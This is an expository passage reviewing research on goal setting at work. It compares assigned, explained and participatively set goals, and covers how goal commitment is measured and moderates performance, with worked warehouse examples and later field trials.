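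In the other case, Latham and Saari introduced goals at a unionized company after the union and management had agreed that taking part would be voluntary, that nobody would be punished for missing a goal, and that higher output would not lead to layoffs. Production rose at first. Then the company changed how it measured production, and the workers, who saw this as a way to punish them, walked out on an unofficial strike. An explanation often contains a promise, and a manager who appears to break it may be worse off than one who assigned the goal without explanation.

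### Explanation among the causes of commitment

In a separate 1988 theory paper, Locke, Latham and Erez classified the influences on commitment as external, interactive or internal. As Gescheidle summarizes it, the external influences are authority, other workers and rewards; the interactive ones are participation and competition; and the internal ones are the expectation of success, self-efficacy and the rewards people give themselves.

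Explanation has no category of its own. It is an external influence because it comes from a person in authority, but an argument that the goal is attainable works by changing the two internal beliefs about success. A discussion can change the same beliefs, which may be why the two methods gave such similar results in the scheduling experiment.

Authority can also influence people without an explanation. In studies that assigned goals in one round and let people choose their own in the next, the goals people chose were as hard as the ones they had been assigned. People seem to have taken the assigned goal as a guide to what was reasonable. An explanation therefore adds to what people already infer from the goal, at least when they respect whoever chose it.

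Gescheidle tested ten possible influences on commitment in a survey at an Air Force organization staffed mainly by hourly workers. Five were significant predictors: rewards, self-efficacy, trust, the expectation of success, and competition, which predicted lower commitment. Participation was not among them, although Gescheidle had expected it to be closely related to commitment. This result gives only limited support to managers who prefer to explain goals rather than set them with workers, because the analysis used stepwise regression, which selects predictors partly for what they add to those already chosen. If workers trust managers who consult them, participation may have been left out because it added little once trust was included.

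John Hollenbeck and Howard Klein proposed a simpler model in 1987, in which commitment depends on how attractive the goal is and how likely the person thinks they are to reach it. A goal's purpose affects how attractive it is, and its attainability affects how likely success seems. Theories of this kind usually multiply the two. Suppose the packer values reaching 50 at 8 out of 10 but gives herself a 10 percent chance, for a product of 0.8. Telling her about the hospital might raise the value to 10 and the product to 1. Convincing her that she has an even chance would raise the product to 4. The hospital would be the better argument for a colleague who is sure she could do 50 but sees no point in it.

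Of the four ingredients, attainability has the most direct support. An explanation arguing that the goal was attainable raised commitment and, among the less able, performance. Purpose also has direct support, but only from one very small comparison and only for commitment. Fair treatment has indirect support from surveys and from Li and Butler's experiment, while the ratings of the experimenters do not suggest that a friendlier tone was responsible.

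## Whether participation helps through knowledge rather than motivation

When a manager explains a goal, she gives the packer information. In a discussion, the packer can also give the manager information and ask about whatever he hasn't understood. Locke came to believe that this exchange is the main benefit of participation, and that people who take part in a decision do better work mostly because they understand the task better or learn a better method.

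Researchers can test this view against Erez's. If Locke is right, a meeting in which nobody learns anything should do little for performance, however much influence people have over the goal. A meeting would also be unnecessary if the manager could supply the same knowledge some other way.

According to Latham and colleagues, theorists who favored participation held that it increases people's understanding of the task, their satisfaction with it and their effort. Locke replied in 1968 that a goal can do all of this without participation, because it clarifies what the work requires, challenges the person and raises effort. Some later results suggested that he had underestimated how much people can learn from a discussion.

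### Students who asked questions

The first such result came by accident, in Latham and Saari's 1979 brainstorming experiment on supportive supervision. Students who helped set their goals outperformed those assigned equally hard goals.

In an earlier brainstorming experiment that year, Latham and Saari had found that students performed similarly whether their goals were assigned or set participatively, and 17 of the 20 students in each group reached their goals. They suggested that participation helped in the second experiment because it led students to ask questions about the task, which gave them a better idea of what the experimenter wanted. A student might ask whether two variations on an idea count as one or two, and one who learns that both count can list many more.

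Latham and Saari thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and one experiment that disagrees with several others may be a fluke. But their explanation does fit the 1981 experiment in which students averaged supervisors' ratings. The discussion in that experiment was almost entirely about what number to set as the goal. If a student proposed a very high or very low goal, the experimenter repeated that it should be difficult but attainable and asked whether it was. Since everyone had already practiced the task, the participating students had little chance to learn anything the others didn't know, and they did no better.

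### Simple and complex programs

If participation helps by improving people's understanding, it should help more when there is more to understand. Campbell and Gingrich (1986), in *The Interactive Effects of Task Complexity and Participation on Task Performance*, tested this in a field experiment with computer programmers. The programmers wrote either a simple program or a complex one, and within each group some were assigned a goal while others helped set theirs.

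Participation improved performance on the complex program but not on the simple one, likely because programmers who discussed the goal for a complex program also had to discuss what the program required. A programmer who asks whether three weeks is realistic will soon ask which features matter most and what form the data will arrive in. For a simple program, the written instructions probably already answer such questions.

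Erez could instead argue that participation might have helped the programmers by making them more determined to finish. A complex program probably also felt like a harder assignment, and commitment matters most when goals are hard. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how much there is to learn about a task while making its goal seem equally hard, or test participation in setting the goal separately from participation in choosing the method.

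### A say in the goal and a say in the method

Latham, Winters and Locke (1994) took the second approach in *Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation*. They gave people a task that was complex for them, so a good task strategy (a method for doing the work) could make a real difference. Some people helped set their goals and others were assigned them, but the researchers held goal difficulty constant. They separately varied whether people worked out a strategy with others or worked alone.

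Working out a strategy with others improved performance and raised self-efficacy, but helping to set the goal did not improve performance. This suggests that the warehouse manager with an hour to spend with the packers should use it to discuss how to pack faster rather than whether the target should be 48 or 50.

Latham, Winters and Locke then used a mediation test to examine why the strategy discussions had helped. Suppose that packers who discuss their methods pack four more orders an hour than those who don't. If the discussions work only by producing better methods, this difference should vanish when we compare packers whose methods are equally good. A researcher can make this comparison statistically by holding the quality of the method constant. If the difference only shrinks to three orders, better methods explain just a quarter of the benefit, but if it vanishes, they can explain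 all of it.

In the 1994 experiment, the quality of people's strategies and their self-efficacy (confidence that they could do the task) together accounted for the whole benefit of the discussions. This is good evidence that the discussions did not help in some other way, such as by making the task more sociable. But people who are good at the task tend to have better strategies, more confidence and higher scores whether or not they discuss anything, so the test may overstate how much strategy and confidence mattered.

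The result also differs from Latham and Steele's 1983 finding that giving students a say in how they assembled toys helped only to the extent that it led them to set difficult goals. Locke's account offers a natural explanation, since there is presumably less to discover about assembling a toy, and students therefore had less to gain from discussing the method.

### Who knows what

In *Participation in Decision Making*, Locke, Alavi and Wagner (1997) turned these ideas into a general account of participation as an exchange of information. They predict that participation helps when the subordinate knows something the superior does not. Whether a meeting is worth holding therefore depends on who is in it, and can differ from one warehouse to another.

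Suppose six packers each pack 40 orders an hour over an eight-hour shift. The order slips print in the sequence the orders arrived, so the packers walk back and forth across the warehouse. If the manager changed a setting to print the slips by aisle, each packer could pack 45 an hour. The manager can call a half-hour meeting at the start of the shift, during which nobody packs, or make a two-minute announcement. The table shows the change in the team's output on the first day, compared with carrying on as before.

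| Who knows that sorting by aisle is faster | Half-hour meeting | Two-minute announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the packers | 105 more orders | No change, because the manager has nothing to announce |
| Only the manager | 105 more orders | 231 more orders |
| Nobody | 120 fewer orders | No change, because the manager has nothing to announce |

If only the packers know the idea, the team makes up the orders lost to the meeting within the day, and the manager could not have achieved this by explaining a target to them. If only the manager knows it, the meeting still raises output, but an announcement would raise it too, with only a fraction of the orders lost. This may be why participation and "tell and sell" often give similar results in laboratories, where the experimenter usually knows at least as much about the task as the students do. If nobody knows the idea, the team loses 120 orders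 to the meeting unless someone happens to think of it there.

The example leaves out any effect on motivation. If having a say in the target made the packers keener, the meeting would do some good in all three cases. One can therefore compare the two accounts by keeping the meeting the same and changing who holds the relevant knowledge. Scully, Kirkpatrick and Locke (1995) examined this question in *Locus of Knowledge as a Determinant of the Effects of Participation*, looking at people's feelings and perceptions as well as their performance. All three are worth measuring because a packer may enjoy being consulted about something she knows nothing about, while the manager gains only her goodwill.

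Knowledge is often split between workers and managers. If a packer knows which aisles are slow and the manager knows when the trucks leave, neither can work out a sensible target alone. Managers also struggle to tell in advance whether the packers know something useful, because recognizing the gap requires some of the missing knowledge. A short conversation may be worth having just to find out, and developers might let an AI agent ask questions before it starts work for the same reason. The idea that participation helps by sharing knowledge has survived as practical advice, and Wagner (2023) titled a chapter in a handbook for managers *Use participation to share information and distribute knowledge*.

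### What the average study finds

Most research on participation covers workplace decisions in general, not only goals, and several meta-analyses have pooled it. Miller and Monge (1986), in *Participation, Satisfaction, and Productivity*, found an average correlation of 0.34 between participation and satisfaction, but only 0.15 between participation and productivity. They also found that participation in goal setting had no strong effect on productivity.

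In further meta-analyses published in 1987, John Wagner and Richard Gooding found an average correlation of about 0.11 between participation and performance when the two measures came from different sources. Participation would then account for little more than one percent of the variation in performance. If half of a group of workers participated and half did not, this correlation would correspond to a performance difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Mento and colleagues had found almost the same difference, 0.21, in the seven experiments by Latham and his collaborators.

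Some researchers thought the averages hid larger effects. In 1988 John Cotton and his colleagues reviewed the evidence by type of participation and concluded that certain forms have strong positive effects. Carrie Leana, Locke and David Schweiger objected that the review's methods were flawed, and Cotton's group disputed most of their criticisms. Wagner then reanalyzed the review and compared it with ten others. In 1994 he wrote that all 11 supported the conclusion that participation can have statistically significant effects on performance and satisfaction, but that these are small enough on average to raise doubts about their practical importance.

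Wagner and Gooding found much larger correlations in studies that measured both participation and its results with one questionnaire than in other studies. In such studies, as in the South African survey of managers' styles, people who like their job or boss can give higher ratings on both measures, regardless of participation's actual effect.

A worker's general feeling about the job can greatly inflate the correlation between two questionnaire answers, even if it has only a small influence on each. Suppose the true correlation between how much say packers have and how much they pack is 0.11. If 30 percent of the variation in each answer comes from this feeling, and the feeling is unrelated to either say or output, the answers will correlate at 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3, or about 0.38. If the researcher takes output from the warehouse's records instead, the feeling affects only the answer about say,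 and the correlation drops to about 0.09.

Crampton and Wagner analyzed 42,934 correlations from 581 articles to see how common this inflation is. They found general evidence of it when people report on both things themselves, but less when one is a demographic fact such as age, which mood has little influence on. A closer analysis of 11,710 of the correlations showed that the inflation affects particular relationships rather than self-report research as a whole, so we can't dismiss a study just because it used a questionnaire. For participation and performance, however, the gap between the two kinds of study is a good reason to trust the smaller figure.

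The same problem affects the more encouraging results in *Perceived Control by Employees* (1986), a meta-analysis that covered both participation and autonomy. Workers who felt they had more control were also more satisfied, committed and motivated, and performed better. Because the meta-analysis looked at perceived control, a general liking for the job could explain part of the pattern. Managers consulting their best workers more often could also explain part of it, since good performance would then lead to participation rather than the reverse.

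### What the averages can say about knowledge

If participation helps only when someone has useful knowledge to share, its average effect should be small. For example, if it raised performance by 0.8 standard deviations in a quarter of workplaces and did nothing in the rest, the average would be 0.2. But a benefit of 0.2 everywhere, perhaps from slightly stronger commitment, would give the same average. To distinguish these possibilities, a reviewer has to sort the studies by something related to knowledge.

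*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Productivity and Satisfaction of Democratic and Autocratic Leadership* comes closest to doing this. It found a correlation between leadership style and group productivity only after accounting for the study's setting and the task's complexity. The finding that complexity matters mildly supports the knowledge account and agrees with the experiment on programmers. But leadership style covers much more than participation, and a complex task can be more discouraging as well as harder to understand.

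*Cognitive and Motivational Frameworks in U.S. Research on Participation* (Wagner, Leana and colleagues, 1997) is a meta-analysis of American studies framed in terms of knowledge or motivation. Comparing the two groups of studies can show whether one found larger effects, but people in a study framed in terms of motivation may still learn from each other. For example, Coch and French were interested in pajama folders at a factory having a say in their new jobs, but the folders also contributed ideas for designing those jobs.

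### Why the two are hard to separate

The best reply to Locke is that knowledge and motivation affect each other. A packer who learns a faster method has better reason to think she can reach 50, so she may try harder. In the 1994 experiment, the strategy discussions raised self-efficacy, which partly explained their success. Erez could fairly point out that confidence is one of the main influences on commitment. On that reading, participation motivated people because they discussed the method, not because they had a say in the goal.

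In an earlier study, from 1984, Locke, Frederick, Lee and Philip Bobko used training that changed both people's strategies and their self-efficacy. Both were related to performance, as were ability and goals. Self-efficacy was more closely related to past performance than to later performance, which suggests that much of it was an accurate reading of people's own record. It still predicted later performance after the researchers took past performance into account, so confidence may contribute something of its own. Confidence about reaching moderate to difficult levels, where a packer might be tempted to give up, predicted performance best.

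An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge and motivation more cleanly by giving one group of packers a better method without discussion, and another group a vote on the target without new information. The 1981 experiment on averaging ratings was close to the second arrangement and produced no gain. This is some evidence that having a say does little for performance by itself, at least over 20 minutes with goals that most people could reach.

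Motivation also affects whether people share what they know. The pressers at the pajama factory had held down their output and turned on a member who produced more, so a presser who discovered a faster method had good reason to keep it to herself. Similarly, if the warehouse packers expect the manager to respond to any improvement by raising the target to 60, they may not mention the printer at the meeting.

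## How much commitment matters and what raises it

Donovan and Radosevich (1998), in *The moderating role of goal commitment on the goal difficulty performance relationship*, pooled the studies that had tested whether hard goals do more for committed people, and found that this effect explained less than 3 percent of the variation in performance. Latham and Erez had both taken it for granted that commitment matters. They wrote with Locke in 1988 that it was "virtually axiomatic" that goal setting fails without commitment, as Wray (2001) recalls in *Goal perceptions and their effects on commitment and affective responses to goals*. Yet *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* still says that the importance of commitment "cannot be overstated".

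These claims conflict less than they seem to. The axiom is about people with no commitment at all, and nobody expects a packer who ignores a target of 50 orders an hour to benefit from it. Researchers have mostly compared people with different degrees of commitment, many of whom were quite willing to pursue the goal. The size of the differences they find depends partly on how they measure commitment and how much it varies among participants.

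### Measuring commitment

In 1989, a year after the joint experiments appeared, Hollenbeck, Williams and Klein published a nine-item questionnaire on goal commitment. People rate how much they agree with statements such as that they are strongly committed to a goal, don't care whether they reach it, or can't realistically expect to. This scale and its variants became the most common measures of goal commitment.

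DeShon and Landis (1997), in *The Dimensionality of the Hollenbeck, Williams, and Klein (1989) Measure*, objected that the questionnaire measures two things on complex tasks. Van Lill and colleagues explain that some items concern commitment itself and others what people think about attaining the goal. A confident packer who doesn't care about the target may then get the same score as a keen one who doubts she can reach it.

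The objection matters a good deal for research on what causes commitment. Even if commitment and confidence are unrelated, the total score will correlate with confidence at about 0.45 if three of the nine items measure only confidence and people answer all items of one kind identically. A researcher who used the full scale could conclude that confidence strongly raises commitment, when the correlation came only from the confidence items in the scale. The overlap could also inflate the link between commitment and performance, since people who expect to do well are often right.

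DeShon then worked with Klein, Hollenbeck and others to settle the matter, much as Latham and Erez had done. *The assessment of goal commitment* (Klein, 2001) combined 17 samples totaling 2,918 people. Earlier studies of the scale had been small, so chance could have produced some of their disagreements. In the combined data, five of the nine items measured a single thing, and they did so equally well regardless of how complex the task was, when commitment was measured, or where the goal came from.

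The 2001 analysis suggests that the five items work the same way whoever set the goal, which is the most useful of these results for the dispute over participation. It means researchers can compare scores directly between people who were assigned a goal and people who helped choose one. Otherwise, a higher score in the participating group might not mean greater determination, because people who helped choose a goal might agree that it is a good one partly because disagreeing would mean admitting a mistake. Neither Latham and Erez nor most of the researchers they were arguing about had this scale.

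Klein, Cooper, Molloy and Swanson introduced an even shorter questionnaire in *The assessment of commitment* (2014). Its four questions can measure commitment to anything, including a goal, a team or an employer. Ohio State University lists the questions. Three ask how committed and dedicated people are and how much they care. The fourth asks to what extent they "have chosen to be committed". This fits Klein's definition of commitment as voluntary, but it could distort the results of an experiment on participation. A packer who had no say in her target may give a low answer because she did not choose it, even if she freely decided to pursue it.

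Van Lill and colleagues think the shorter scales leave out too much. Their 18-item questionnaire covers beliefs about the goal, feelings toward it, dedication and several kinds of intention. They found that a general factor accounted for much of what the answers had in common, while the separate parts added a little. One part measures whether people would neglect other tasks to reach their manager's goals. A packer who would neglect returns to do so is committed in a sense, but her manager may not be pleased.

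### Private goals as a measure of commitment

Some researchers have followed Hannan in measuring commitment by the gap between a person's private goal and the assigned one. If the packer's manager assigns her a goal of 50 and she aims for 45, the gap is 5.

Studies by Tubbs (1993) suggested that the result depends on which concept of commitment researchers measure. Tubbs thought discrepancies were a better measure than questionnaires. Wright, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994) replied in *On the Meaning and Measurement of Goal Commitment* that discrepancy measures have theoretical, practical and empirical problems of their own.

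The discrepancy between a person's assigned and private goals could be misleading. Suppose that one packer is assigned a goal of 50 and another a goal of 60, but both privately aim for 45. Their discrepancies are 5 and 15, but they will probably pack about the same amount. Anyone who knows the assigned goal and the discrepancy can work out the private goal, so a discrepancy may predict performance only because the private goal does. Webb (2001), in *Managerial Goal Commitment in a Strategic Performance Measurement System*, cites studies of salespeople and production workers in which people with harder personal goals performed better.

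A discrepancy is also a poor measure of persistence. A packer who aims for exactly 50 but will give up the first time the scanner jams has a discrepancy of zero. But a private goal is a more precise statement of intent than "strongly committed". It seems best to collect both measures, as researchers often have.

Donovan and Radosevich found that the type of measure significantly affected how strongly commitment appeared to change the effect of hard goals. This supports Tubbs's general point, whichever measure one prefers. Two studies can disagree about whether commitment matters because one asked people how determined they were and the other asked what number they were aiming for.

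### How commitment changes the effect of a hard goal

Researchers usually test whether commitment is a moderator with an equation of this form:

P = b₀ + b₁D + b₂C + b₃DC

P is performance, D is goal difficulty and C is commitment. The last term multiplies difficulty by commitment, so one extra unit of difficulty changes performance by b₁ + b₃C. Harder goals help everyone equally if b₃ is zero, and help committed people more if it is positive.

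Suppose difficulty (D), commitment (C) and performance are each standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that difficulty and commitment are independent. The product DC then has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with D and C. If b₁ is 0.40 and b₃ is 0.15, DC explains 0.15², or about 2 percent, of the variation in performance.

The effect is larger than that sounds. The slope on difficulty is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 for people one standard deviation above the average in commitment and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 for people one standard deviation below, so a harder goal raises performance more than twice as much in the committed group. If the packers' targets have a standard deviation of 5 orders an hour and their output has a standard deviation of 6, raising the target by 5 gets 3.3 more orders an hour from a committed packer and 1.5 from an uncommitted one. Over an eight-hour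 shift, that is about 26 extra orders against 12.

The same equation gives the effect of commitment as b₂ + b₃D. If b₂ and b₃ are both 0.15, an extra standard deviation of commitment adds 0.30 to performance when the goal is hard (D = 1) and nothing when it is easy (D = −1).

With these numbers, harder goals would start to reduce performance only when commitment was more than 2.67 standard deviations below average. If commitment follows a bell curve, about four people in a thousand have commitment that low. Erez and Zidon found such a reversal among their engineers and technicians, but they had deliberately tried to make people reject the goals. A manager would rarely see this reversal in an ordinary group.

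Under the same assumptions, an effect that explains just under 3 percent of the variation would correspond to a b₃ of about 0.17 and slopes of 0.57 and 0.23. So Donovan and Radosevich's result doesn't show whether commitment is important, because "less than 3 percent" covers both an effect of this size and effects close to zero.

Small studies will usually miss an effect of this size. With the coefficients above, a study would need about 280 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction. With 60 people the chance is about one in four, so we should expect mostly unsuccessful tests even if the moderation is real.

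Goal difficulty and commitment are often related. Kollar describes a program for people with type 2 diabetes that assigned some of them a goal of eight servings a day of foods that raise blood sugar slowly, and others a goal of six. Those assigned six were significantly more committed. When harder goals lower commitment, few people have both a hard goal and high commitment, the combination that should bring the greatest benefit. The harder goal also has less effect because people try less to reach it.

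### What the pooled studies found

According to Wray, a 1992 meta-analysis by Wofford, Goodwin and Premack found that committed people were significantly more likely to achieve their goals. But people can achieve an easy goal without performing well. The diabetics with six servings to eat were more committed and also had less to do. If people commit more readily to easy goals and reach them more often, commitment and achievement will be correlated even if commitment has no effect.

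Klein, Wesson and colleagues (1999) conducted the largest of the three meta-analyses, *Goal commitment and the goal-setting process*. Across 83 independent samples, they found that commitment matters most when goals are difficult. Webb, who counts 66 studies in the meta-analysis, reports that this pattern held across laboratory and field settings, and that commitment also correlated significantly with performance. Wray calls the effect on performance strong.

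This result and Donovan and Radosevich's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Pooling many samples can make us fairly sure that an effect exists even if it explains little of the variation in performance, most of which comes from things like ability. The two meta-analyses agree on the direction of the effect, which is more informative than the adjectives used to describe it.

Studies differ on how strongly commitment is related to performance. Klein and Kim found a high correlation between commitment and sales among 105 salespeople. In *A test of goal commitment as a moderator* (1996), students set their own goals for three exams. Goal level predicted their results, but neither commitment nor its interaction with goal level added significantly to the prediction.

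Kollar did find the interaction, among college students whose university had required them to attend a program on risky drinking. The program assigned them the goal of drinking less. Among students who thought this at least moderately difficult, the most committed spent fewer hours drinking and suffered fewer bad consequences than the less committed. Because the students had not asked for help, their commitment probably varied more than it does among volunteers. But Kollar did not manipulate commitment, and the most committed students may have been those who would have cut down anyway.

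Commitment may also change how people respond to feedback. Renn studied rehabilitation counselors at a state agency in 2003. *Goal Commitment* reports that feedback was associated with better performance among highly committed counselors and worse performance among less committed ones. Telling the packer that she is at 44 may help if she wants to reach 50, but if she never accepted that target, it may only remind her that someone is counting her output.

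As with goal acceptance, the evidence that commitment is associated with performance is stronger than the evidence that it affects performance. Experimenters can change commitment only by changing something else, such as the reward or the explanation, which might affect performance in other ways.

### When everyone is committed

Erez had complained that commitment varied too little in Latham's experiments to show its effect. Rakestraw made the same criticism of the wider literature in *The Role of Commitment in the Success of Goal Setting*, arguing that researchers had failed to confirm Locke's account mainly because they could not find or create enough variation in commitment.

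The size of this problem can be calculated. Suppose that commitment and performance correlate at r in a group where commitment varies freely, and put both on a standard scale. Commitment then explains r² of the variance in performance, and other causes account for the remaining 1 − r². Now select people whose commitment has only a fraction u of the original standard deviation. Each point of commitment is still worth as much as before and the other causes are unchanged, but commitment now contributes only u²r² to the variance. The correlation in the selected group is therefore:

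r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Halving only the spread in commitment lowers a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20 / √0.88, or about 0.21. A researcher would need about 47 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, but about 170 for a correlation of 0.21.

The interaction loses more explanatory power. In the earlier illustration it explained about 2 percent of the variation in performance, but it explains only about half of one percent if everyone's commitment is clustered around one standard deviation above the original average, with half the spread. The average slope on difficulty rises to 0.55. A researcher would find that hard goals work very well and that commitment appears to hardly matter, even though hard goals work so well because nearly everyone is committed. This is close to what Latham reported from his own experiments.

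If most such studies recruited cooperative volunteers, pooling them will still understate how much commitment matters in a warehouse where half the packers don't take the target seriously. The exam study may have the same problem, since students who choose their own goals have little reason to reject them.

This argument can explain away almost any failure to find an effect, so a researcher who uses it should show that commitment did vary less than usual. The smaller correlation is still accurate for a manager whose packers are all willing, because she can learn little about their output from the remaining differences in their commitment. But the formula gives her a reason not to assume that commitment would still matter so little after an unpopular change to the targets.

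### What makes people commit

Hollenbeck and Klein's 1987 model, known as an expectancy model, remains the usual starting point for explaining commitment. Wray sets out what they thought influences its two judgments, how attractive the goal is and how likely success seems:

| | How attractive reaching the goal is | How likely reaching it seems |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Whether others know about the goal, how freely the person took it on, how explicit it is, rewards, competition | Other people's goals, commitment and performance; complexity of the task; obstacles; the supervisor's support |
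| The person | Need for achievement, endurance, a driven ("Type A") personality, commitment to the organization, involvement in the job | Ability, past success, self-esteem, belief that results depend on one's own actions |

The list doesn't include participation, but having a say in the goal would most naturally count as taking it on freely, which makes the goal more attractive. A vote in front of colleagues, like Lewin's, also lets others know about the goal. An assurance that the goal is attainable falls under the model's other factor, the chances of success. On this model, then, participation and "tell and sell" can produce equal commitment in different ways, and neither is necessary if something else makes the goal attractive and seem attainable.

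Webb tested both judgments with 56 managers with an average of 19 years' experience. Each worked through two scenarios in which a company assigned financial and non-financial goals. Webb varied how clearly the non-financial measures, such as customer satisfaction, were linked to financial results, and how achievable the non-financial goals were. Both affected how willing the managers were to commit to the financial goals as well as the non-financial ones. The link to profits gave a reason to pursue the non-financial goals, so the result supports explaining a goal's purpose as well as arguing that people can reach it. However, the companies were imaginary, so the managers never had to work toward the goals.

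Rewards seem to work as the model predicts. In several experiments that Webb reviews, incentives made reaching a goal more attractive, which raised commitment. But the type of incentive affects the goals people choose. In two experiments with simple tasks, people paid for each unit set themselves harder goals than people who earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Accounting researchers have likewise found that managers with such bonuses set budgets below what they expect to achieve. A packer who gets a bonus for meeting her target has a reason to argue for 45 instead of 50 when she discusses it with her manager. She may be fully committed to 45, but her manager may still have done better by assigning 50.

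Other findings fit the model less well. Hollenbeck and Klein thought ability raises commitment by making success seem more likely, but several studies have found that it also has a direct effect. *Determinants of goal commitment in an incentive-paid workforce* reports a test of a revised version of the model among employees whose pay depended on their output. The test found no support for any of the proposed influences causing individual workers' commitment. This is a poor result for a model built to explain motivation at work, although the pay may have been reason enough to work hard, or commitment may again have varied too little to reveal an effect.

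Wray's study of people's goals at work is the most favorable to Erez. It measured 25 features of a goal, including its origin, and found that people became more committed when they valued the goal more or thought success more likely. Origin strongly influenced how much people valued a goal, and a sense of control strongly influenced how likely they thought success was. The value of the goal was linked to positive feelings and the expectation of success to negative ones, which suggests that a doubtful packer may be anxious even about a target she believes in. These findings rest on what people said about their own goals, and someone who likes a goal may be more likely to think of it as her own.

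Wray then tried to change these perceptions through motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which the interviewer draws out people's own reasons for acting. People who had the interview did not differ from a control group in how they saw their goals or how often they achieved them. This suggests that a good conversation does not necessarily raise commitment, though the study did not test participation in setting a goal.

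Once people have a goal, planning how to reach it may help them more than negotiating it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 21 studies of a technique in which people imagine reaching a goal, identify the obstacles, and decide in advance how to respond to them. The technique improved goal attainment by 0.34 standard deviations, which would put the average person who used it above about 63 percent of those who did not. The improvement was 0.47 standard deviations when people worked with an experimenter and 0.28 when they worked from documents. The true effects may be smaller, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The packer might therefore gain more from spending ten minutes planning what to do when the scanner jams than from spending them negotiating her target.

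Other recent research has shifted from who set the goal to why people pursue it. Sezer (2024) combined more than 25 years of work on self-concordance, the extent to which a goal fits a person's own interests and values. The analysis separates autonomous motives, such as believing in the goal, from controlled ones, such as pressure or guilt. These motives don't correspond exactly to participation and assignment. The packer may believe in a target that her manager chose, and feel pressured to meet one that she proposed herself in front of the whole team.

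## Later trials of assigned, shared and self-chosen goals

The 1988 experiments were short and had low stakes. Since then, researchers have compared ways of setting goals in studies that lasted weeks or months and involved people with more at stake. Several of these studies found better results when people had a say in their goals, which casts some doubt on the conclusion that explaining an assigned goal works just as well. But none of them randomized people to either a shared goal or an equally hard, well-explained assigned goal.

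### Technicians who helped design their own measures

Kleingeld, van Tuijl and Algera (2004) present the most direct challenge in *Participation in the design of performance management systems*. They studied field service technicians at a Dutch photocopier supplier that was introducing ProMES, a system for measuring people's performance and reporting the results to them. Some technicians helped design the system, others received a "tell and sell" introduction to it, and a third group served as a control.

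Once technicians began receiving feedback on their own results, both those who had participated and those who had only heard an explanation improved significantly compared with the control group. Those who had participated improved significantly more, were more satisfied with the program and found the feedback more useful.

Kleingeld and colleagues had argued that an explanation is a poor substitute for participation when the issue is sensitive and important. They meant formal, direct, long-term participation that gives people a lot of influence. Spending a few minutes agreeing on a number with an experimenter is a much weaker treatment, so the 1988 result may hold for brief discussions but not for this kind of participation.

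The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign people to groups. The participating technicians may have had a better supervisor or more room to improve. They also helped decide what to measure, which is different from deciding how high to set the goal, so the study did not test whether a shared goal works better than an equally hard assigned one.

Suppose a warehouse starts scoring packers on orders per hour. A packer who handles glassware knows the score will make her look slow because her orders take longer to wrap. If she helps design the system, she can ask the manager to count glassware separately. Even a good explanation of the original measure wouldn't fix this problem.

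The technicians' result fits Locke's view that participation helps by sharing knowledge. In *High Job Performance Through Co-Developing Performance Measures With Employees*, Groen, Wilderom and Wouters (2017) report that Kleingeld and colleagues credited both knowledge and motivation, because the technicians understood their priorities and methods better and were more committed to the measures and goals.

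Groen and colleagues also surveyed 95 employees and 88 of their managers in a range of jobs. Employees who had more influence over their performance measures got better ratings from their managers. They also thought the measures were better and felt more capable of performing well, which helped explain the link. The researchers had expected employees' attitudes and social pressure to help explain it too, but of these three factors, the results supported only feeling capable. Participation may have made good performance seem more achievable without making people want it more, though managers may also consult their best employees more often.

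People who help choose a measure could pick one that is easy to score well on. Groen and colleagues expect few to do so, because employees who feel fairly treated want to treat their employer fairly too. That seems reasonable where workers trust the company, but the pressers at the pajama factory would probably have picked an easy measure.

### Step goals for people at risk of heart disease

The best randomized evidence for choice comes from the ENGAGE trial, reported by Patel, Bachireddy and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of Goal-Setting Approaches Within a Gamification Intervention to Increase Physical Activity*. They recruited 500 adults from lower-income neighborhoods in and around Philadelphia who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. All wore step counters. The control group got daily feedback but no goals. Four other groups played a 16-week game in which they lost points whenever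 they missed their daily step goal. The researchers then ended the game and followed everyone for eight more weeks.

The four groups differed only in whether people chose their goals and whether the goal applied in full immediately or increased gradually over the first eight weeks. The table shows how much more each group increased its daily steps than the control group did during the second eight weeks. Penn Medicine's *Choosing personal exercise goals then tackling them immediately is key* gives the approximate figures for the three less successful groups.

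| | Full goal from the start | Goal raised gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen | 1,384 | 500 to 600 |
| Assigned | 500 to 600 | 500 to 600 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the most successful group runs from 805 to 1,963 steps. In the eight weeks after the game ended, this group still led the control group by 1,391 steps. The 1988 experiments could not have detected a lasting effect of this kind.

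These figures compare each group with the control group, not with one another. If the groups were equally large and variable, people who chose their goals and started immediately led those with immediate assigned goals by about 800 steps, with an interval from roughly 200 to 1,450. Choosing made little apparent difference to people whose goals rose gradually. Averaged over both schedules, the advantage of choosing was about 400 steps, with an interval starting at around zero.

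According to Physician's Weekly, Patel and colleagues thought that people who chose their goals were more motivated because they felt they had a say in their experience. They suggested that gradual goals discouraged people because the target kept moving away. Both explanations are plausible, but a feeling of ownership can't be enough on its own, since people in one of the gradual groups had also chosen their goals.

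The trial did not hold goal difficulty constant either. The assigned goal was 2,000 more steps a day than a person usually took. Participants who chose their own goals could pick any increase from 1,000 to 3,000 steps and change it within that range at any time, so their goals could be easier, harder or better suited to them.

The game's rules made a suitable goal especially valuable. Players began each week with 70 points, lost 10 for each day they missed their goal, and needed at least 40 to move up a level. Someone who walked 1,200 extra steps every day would move up a level each week with a chosen goal of 1,000, but drop a level each week with the assigned goal of 2,000.

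*Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* compared adaptive goals with fixed ones in a year-long trial. The odds that a person did at least some moderate or vigorous activity on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with fixed ones. Part of the advantage in ENGAGE may therefore come from being able to adjust a goal, and a manager could also adjust an employee's goal without letting her choose it.

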